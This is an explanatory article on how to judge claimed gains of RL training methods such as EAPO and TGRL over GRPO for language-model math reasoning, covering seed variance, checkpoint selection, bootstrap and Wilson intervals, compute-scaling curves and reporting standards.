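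Papers on some newer methods also report large gains over GRPO on mathematics. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed EAPO, which gives more credit to tokens the model was uncertain about when the answer is right, and more blame to tokens it was confident about when the answer is wrong. With Qwen3-4B-Base, EAPO averaged 31.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 24.5% for GRPO.

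The configuration lists a single training seed, so there is no direct measurement of the spread between runs. But Yeo and colleagues also trained every combination of three rules for credit and three for blame:

| | More blame on confident tokens | Equal blame | More blame on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More credit to uncertain tokens | 31.0% (EAPO) | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Equal credit | 26.1% | 24.5% (GRPO) | 22.9% |
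| More credit to confident tokens | 24.0% | 23.1% | 22.6% |

If the idea is right, scores in the grid should fall from left to right and from top to bottom, and they do in every row and column. Only 42 of the 362,880 ways to order nine scores have this property, so if all nine rules were equally good, it would occur by chance about once in 8,600 attempts. This is good evidence that how credit is divided among tokens affects training, even though each rule has only one run. A second grid, with the 8-billion-parameter base model, shows the same general pattern but not a perfect order.

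The grid is weaker evidence for the exact size of the gain, because a few points of EAPO's score could still be luck. EAPO's lead over GRPO was also much smaller on two models that already reasoned at length, at about 2.0 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for an OLMo model. With one run each, differences of that size could easily be chance.

Lin and colleagues' own method, TGRL, also did better than GRPO. It samples one answer per problem at a low temperature and three at a higher one, then learns from the high-temperature answers according to how they compare with the whole group. Its six-benchmark average was 2.4 points above GRPO's on the 14-billion-parameter model and 4.0 points on the 32-billion one. Because AIME is small, they repeated its evaluations with five seeds, and they describe the gaps as "comparable to or larger than" the standard deviation between seeds. But these appear to be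 evaluation seeds, so the results don't establish whether a second training run would give the same lead.

The length limit may also explain some of TGRL's lead over GRPO on mathematics. Lin and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, and Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on AIME'24 before training and 63.4% after training with TGRL. Yeo and colleagues trained reasoning models with a limit of 38,912 tokens, and in their evaluation the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 67.9% before any reinforcement learning. The tighter limit therefore probably lowered Qwen3-14B's score. During training, TGRL's answers were shorter than GRPO's and reached the limit less often, so more of them may have been completed.

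TGRL's results on agent tasks don't depend on AIME. Averaged over three seeds, it completed 86.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 74.8% for GRPO and 80.4% for the older PPO. The lead over GRPO is large enough to take seriously, though the average doesn't show how much the seeds differed. PPO is the fairer comparison because it is the stronger of the two standard baselines here.

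### Faster learning or a higher plateau

Even when one algorithm really is ahead, it may only be learning faster, in which case the other would catch up with more training, or it may reach a level the other never would. A comparison after a fixed number of steps can't show which. Yeo and colleagues' runs were short, with 100 rounds of 128 answers, or 12,800 in total. The run by Huang and colleagues described earlier used about 50 times as many answers.

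Khatri and colleagues tried to separate speed from final level in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which calls its recommended recipe ScaleRL. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and fitted a curve to the results. If $R_0$ is the score before training and $C$ is the compute used so far, the curve is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

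Here $A$ is the plateau, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. The table shows three hypothetical algorithms that all start at 20% and have $B = 1$.

| Compute used | X: plateau 60%, halfway at 1,000 GPU-hours | Y: plateau 60%, halfway at 2,000 | Z: plateau 70%, halfway at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 40.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
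| 4,000 | 52.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| 16,000 | 57.6% | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 59.2% | 68.1% |

After 1,000 GPU-hours, X looks clearly best and Z worst. Later, X's lead over Y almost disappears, and Z overtakes both. The results in the first row are correct, but anyone relying on them alone would choose the wrong algorithm for a long run.

Khatri and colleagues found that many popular changes, including how to average the loss and normalize the advantages, mostly affected how fast models learned and had little effect on where performance plateaued. This agrees with Bay and Yearick's analysis, in which GRPO and Dr. GRPO weight problems differently during training, but the best possible model under both is one that solves every problem. Faster learning is still valuable because compute is expensive. Lin and colleagues claim such a speedup for TGRL, which they report reached a target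 accuracy in 6.4 hours, compared with 10.0 for DAPO.

GSPO and CISPO, however, both reached a higher plateau than DAPO's loss, and Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO for their final recipe. CISPO scored 0.15% in Li's study, but its success here suggests that the implementation or settings caused that failure. So the choice of algorithm can matter in a long training run, even though most small variations on GRPO don't.

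A fitted plateau is unreliable if the run stops before the curve starts to bend, because a high plateau with slow learning and a low plateau with fast learning can fit the same points almost equally well. Khatri and colleagues also measured progress mainly on held-out problems from the same source as the training data, so a higher plateau there doesn't guarantee better results on other tasks.

Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers had one of the largest effects in the study, although it didn't change the algorithm. It raised the plateau from 52% to 61%, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them then assigned more similar probabilities to each token. A detail like this in two teams' codebases could easily affect their results more than the difference between their algorithms.

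## How to check a claimed gain, with a worked example

Researchers can check a claimed gain in stages, starting with tests that take minutes and leaving new training runs until last. If the lead disappears when they rescore the two models, they don't need to use a week of GPU time on it. The table lists nine checks, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Check | Fault it catches | Cost | What it misses |
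|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore both models in one setup | Different prompts, length limits or answer extractors | About 1,000 answers per model for AIME'24 | Anything that went wrong in training |
| Paired test over problems | A lead that depends on a few problems | Seconds, using the stored answers | Luck in the training run |
| One checkpoint rule for every method | A best checkpoint compared with an ordinary one | Nothing, if chosen in advance | Selection of settings and benchmarks |
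| Problems newer than the base model | Memorized problems, and choices fitted to the old test | A few thousand answers per model | Habits that suit every contest problem |
| Held-out task | Habits that work only on the training task | A few thousand answers and another checker | Whether the gain is real within mathematics |
| Random-reward control | A gain that doesn't depend on correct answers | One training run per method | Luck, since these runs vary widely |
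| Second model family | A gain peculiar to one base model | At least two training runs | Luck in those runs |
| Baseline tuned with equal effort | A poorly trained GRPO | As many trial runs as the new method had | Bugs in shared code |
| Several training seeds | A lucky run | About five runs per method for a gain of 2 or 3 points | Faults that affect every run |

The checks down to the held-out task need only trained models, so outsiders can run most of them if the researchers release their checkpoints. The checks after it require new training.

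Rescoring comes first because it often changes a score by more than the claimed gain. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* rescored 14 published results from seven models, using 32 answers per problem. Eight came out lower than published and six higher. On AIME'24, Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, while DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had already scored Open-RS3, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR on the same test. Their scores differ from the newer ones by 1.2 to 3.2 points, but the published scores are about 5 to 17 points above both. *Hidden Costs* attributes some of the gaps to scores averaged over many answers, such as avg@64, but averaging can't explain them because it makes a score more precise without raising it.

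Both models should also generate answers in the same way, and that method should match the claim. Verma describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that led by 16.7 points when the models always took the most likely next token, but trailed by 23.6 points when their long-reasoning mode was on.

The choice of checkpoint can matter as much. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained TTRL on their larger pool of problems, its AIME'24 score peaked at 41.4% and ended at 39.4%. They used the final score for every method in that comparison, because finding the peak requires labeled problems, which neither TTRL nor their own method, CANON, is supposed to need. CANON scored 41.7%, 2.3 points above TTRL's final score. It would have led TTRL's best checkpoint by 0.3 points, though that comparison would have favored TTRL.

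Equal tuning means giving each method the same number of trial runs on the same validation problems. The CANON experiments did not meet this standard, because the team chose CANON's learning rate from three values using separate problems but ran TTRL and GRPO at the rate in TTRL's released code.

A random-reward control for a new algorithm needs two runs, one with the new algorithm and one with GRPO. If the new algorithm beats GRPO by about two points with both random and correct rewards, it probably isn't learning more from correct answers.

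### An invented claim

Suppose a paper reports that a new method scores 39.3% on AIME'24 and GRPO scores 37.0%, both as avg@32. The researchers trained each method once. They scored ten checkpoints of the new method and reported the best, but scored only GRPO's final checkpoint. (The claim is invented, but each of its features is common.)

The new method got 377 of 960 answers right and GRPO got 355 of 960, so the 2.3-point lead is 22 answers. Each model's score has evaluation noise of 0.85 points, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.85 ≈ 1.2 points. The lead is 1.9 standard errors, which looks almost significant.

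That calculation treats the two trained models as fixed. If repeated training runs also differ by a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{2\,(0.85^2 + 1^2)} \approx 1.9$$

and the lead is only 1.2 standard errors. Picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints would add about 1.3 points on average, which leaves a lead of 1.0. The last column below gives the chance that a method exactly as good as GRPO would lead by 2.3 points or more.

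| What the calculation includes | Expected lead with no real gain | Standard error | Chance of a 2.3-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 0 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Sampled answers and training runs | 0 | 1.9 | 11% |
| Both, and the best of ten checkpoints | 1.3 | 1.7 | 28% |

The standard error is slightly smaller in the last row because the best of ten scores varies less than a single score. If the standard deviation between training runs were 2 points, the 28% would become 37%.

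Picking the best checkpoint could explain the whole lead if the new method's checkpoints also differ in true accuracy. GRPO's checkpoints might vary just as much, but nobody picked the best of those.

The evidence therefore supports a claim about one checkpoint's score, but it doesn't show whether the new algorithm is better than GRPO. After subtracting 1.3 points for selection, a rough 95% interval for the new algorithm's advantage over GRPO on these problems runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points.

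Scoring both final checkpoints with fresh answers takes the least compute and removes the unequal selection. Training both methods again with several new seeds and reporting every final checkpoint would be the most informative next step, because rescoring can't show how much of the lead came from luck in training. About five runs per method would be enough to detect a true gain of 2.3 points 80% of the time. Detecting a true gain of 1 point equally often would take about 27 runs per method.

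The researchers should also score the new runs on recent contests, because more training runs don't reduce the error from using only 30 problems.

### The paired bootstrap, step by step

Whether the 22 extra answers are convincing depends partly on which problems they come from. A paired bootstrap measures this:

1. For each of the 30 problems, calculate the share of the 32 answers that each method got right, and subtract GRPO's share from the new method's.
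2. Average the 30 differences. This gives the reported lead of 2.3 points.
3. Draw 30 problems at random from the list, allowing repeats. Some problems will appear two or three times and others not at all.
4. Average the differences for the problems drawn. Each draw keeps a problem's two scores together, which is what makes the test paired.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten thousand times, sort the averages, and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The rest span the 95% interval.

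Suppose the new method got three more answers right than GRPO on each of 14 problems, two fewer on each of ten, and the same number on the other six. That is a net gain of 22 correct answers, and the interval for the gain runs from about −0.2 to 4.8 points.

Now suppose all 22 came from one problem and the methods tied on the other 29. In 36% of the draws, that problem doesn't appear and the lead is zero. In others, the problem appears two or three times and the lead doubles or triples, so the interval runs from 0 to 6.9 points. No draw shows GRPO ahead, because GRPO isn't ahead on any of the 30 problems and the bootstrap can only reuse those. A different exam could easily include a problem that GRPO solves more often, so this interval is too optimistic.

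Testing on more problems usually narrows the interval around a measured gain. After training on AMC problems, CANON scored 7.0 points higher than its untrained model on AIME'24 (interval 3.3 to 11.0) and 2.5 points higher on AIME'25 (interval −1.9 to 6.8). Over both years combined, the gain was 4.7 points, with a narrower interval of 2.0 to 7.7.

### Why the usual interval fails on 30 problems

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With 30 problems, the approximation can be poor, especially when a model gets very few right. The Wilson interval, an older alternative, works better:

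$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the fraction of right answers, $N$ is the number of problems and $z$ is 1.96. For one answer to each of 30 problems, the two methods give these intervals:

| Right answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 1 of 30 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
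| 9 of 30 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% |

In the first row, the usual interval implies that the model could never solve such a problem, and in the second it includes negative accuracies. A model with a true accuracy of 10% gets zero or one right in 18% of tests, and the usual interval excludes that 10% each time. Overall, the supposed 95% interval would contain this model's true accuracy only 81% of the time, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval.

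Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this effect across many simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests, as they were when two models answered the same questions. For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. For a paired comparison, they recommend a Bayesian model that allows the two language models' results to be correlated.

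That paired model is built for one right-or-wrong answer per question, so it would need adapting for avg@32. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a model for groups of related questions. It could treat the 32 answers to one problem as a group, but it covers only one language model at a time. Until a suitable version is in common use, a paired bootstrap is still worth doing on AIME, as long as readers treat an interval that barely excludes zero as inconclusive.

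### What the published standards ask for

Two sets of recommendations cover much of this ground.

| | Hochlehnert and colleagues | *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring | At least ten seeds on small tests, with mean and standard deviation | At least three seeds, with 95% intervals |
| Sampling | Temperature and top-p tuned for each model, then fixed for all tasks | The same number of attempts for base and trained models, with scores plotted against that number |
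| Grading | An extractor that recognizes equivalent answers | Robustness tests wherever a language model does the grading |
| Contamination | No specific rule | A partial-prompt test and a clean test set, such as AIME'25 |
| Other measures | A long enough length limit and the right chat template | Confidence compared with accuracy, and how often the model declines to answer |
| Release | Code, prompts, outputs and a software container | Prompts, seeds and settings |

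The invented claim would pass Hochlehnert and colleagues' test for repeated scoring, since 32 answers per problem are more than ten. But their seeds are evaluation seeds, so a single training run meets the requirement. The other paper doesn't specify which kind of seed it means, but its own three must be evaluation seeds because it tested models that other teams had already trained. Neither list includes a rule for choosing checkpoints. Tuning the temperature for each model is fairer than using one that suits only some of them, but the tuning has to use separate problems, or it becomes another way of selecting on the test.

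Three runs also give a very wide interval. When researchers estimate the standard deviation from the same three scores, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average.

The releases that Chandak and colleagues ask for would let outsiders do many of the checks themselves. Running a paired bootstrap or trying another extractor, for example, requires a model's individual answers, not just average scores.

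*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for research on agents, shows why stored answers are useful. It lists 37 cases in which reporting rules differ. Only five compare different rules on the same stored output, so any difference in the result must come from the rule. Another 13 compare separate runs or reports on the same model and workload, so other differences may have contributed.

### What papers report in 2026

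There appears to be no systematic count of how many RLVR papers follow these recommendations. Some evidence comes from the checklists attached to papers, where researchers state whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) answers no, citing a limited budget and similar practice in influential earlier papers. *Composition-RL* (2026) answers that it follows the standard recipe for pass@1, which doesn't address significance. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) says error bars are "rarely reported in LLM RLVR studies" because of the cost. Three papers are a small sample, but their answers suggest that leaving out repeated runs is still an accepted practice.

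Other papers from the same year do much more. *RL-IF* (2026), on tracing which training data influenced a model, uses at least three random seeds in every experiment and reports standard errors. Chang and colleagues list all five training runs separately in their study of answer formats. Four runs made the model much worse at following a request for a different format, but the fifth made it 2.5 points better, so with a single run they would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the problem.

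Mao and colleagues treat each training seed, not each test question, as one independent result. They compare conditions with a permutation test, which pairs the runs by seed and calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of the differences would produce a total at least as large in either direction. The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a normal distribution, but it does need enough runs. Three pairs allow only eight possible sets of signs, so even three wins out of three give a *p*-value of 25%. A *p*-value below 5% requires at least six pairs. They also correct for making 290 comparisons.

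Some papers fall between these extremes, evaluating carefully but training only once. Yeo and colleagues scored 32 answers per problem, used Qwen and OLMo models, and included AIME'26 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament, both newer than the Qwen3 models they trained. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their method EAPO beat GRPO by 7.7 points on AIME'24, 8.2 on AIME'26 and 7.5 on the tournament, so memorized test problems probably don't explain the lead. But the main results have no error bars. The size of the lead also depends on the baseline. On the 8-billion-parameter base model, EAPO averaged 7.2 points more than GRPO but only 0.9 more than RLRT, the strongest rival in the comparison.

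The CANON paper covers more of the nine checks than most papers do. Gkountouras and colleagues trained seven models from four families on the unlabeled problems of five benchmarks, and 34 of the 35 scores improved. As their counterpart to a random-reward control, they replaced the solution that guides training with a meaningless placeholder, and the gain on AMC fell from 10.5 points to 0.6. When they used a solution to the wrong problem, the gain was 3.9 points, so some of the gain doesn't depend on the content of the right solution. They also searched the training pool for text shared with the held-out tests and found none. Their AIME'26 result is much weaker, because the model's majority answers were correct on two more of the 29 problems.

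### When many training runs cost too much

Nobody can afford to train the largest models ten times, but researchers often do many training runs to cover more methods and starting models rather than to repeat one comparison. The main results in Yeo and colleagues' paper include 24 trained models, six methods on each of four starting models. The same number of runs would have allowed 12 of EAPO and 12 of GRPO on one starting model. Testing four starting models is still useful, since EAPO's average was higher than GRPO's on all four, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the methods were equally good. But it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the gain on any one model.

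Using a larger test is the way to learn more from each training run with the least extra compute. Scoring 120 recent contest problems with 32 answers each takes 3,840 answers, compared with the roughly 640,000 that Huang and colleagues' training run generated. If the extra problems are similar to AIME'24 and training runs differ by the same amount on them, the lower evaluation noise would reduce the runs needed per method from five to four for the invented claim, and from 27 to 19 for a true gain of 1 point. A larger test can't reduce the remaining noise, which comes from training.

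A team can do much of the early work on a model with one or two billion parameters, repeating its experiments and dropping the ideas that don't help. It can then test the remaining one or two on the large model. The large runs are still necessary because the ranking of ideas may change with model size, but a large gain in those runs is more believable if many small runs have already shown the same effect.

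Sequential testing avoids runs that turn out to be unnecessary. Researchers plan a maximum of, say, 12 runs per method and compare the results after 4, 8 and 12. They can stop early if the lead is large enough, but the threshold has to be stricter than usual. Testing three times at 1.96 standard errors would raise the rate of false improvements from 5% to about 11%, whereas a threshold of 2.29 keeps it at 5%. Suppose each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, known from earlier experiments. A true gain of 3 points would then end the experiment after the first four runs of each method more than 80% of the time. Without a plan, adding runs until the result becomes significant is another form of selection.

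Some claims need only a few runs. For example, GRPO might collapse in all four of its runs and a new method in none of its four. If both were equally likely to collapse, that split would occur by chance only once in 70 attempts. Verma also accepts a single seed for measurements such as training speed, if repeated batches show little variation.

A team that can do only one run can still report its result accurately. In the invented example, the team could say that the best of ten checkpoints from one run scored 2.3 points higher on AIME'24 than the final checkpoint of one GRPO run.
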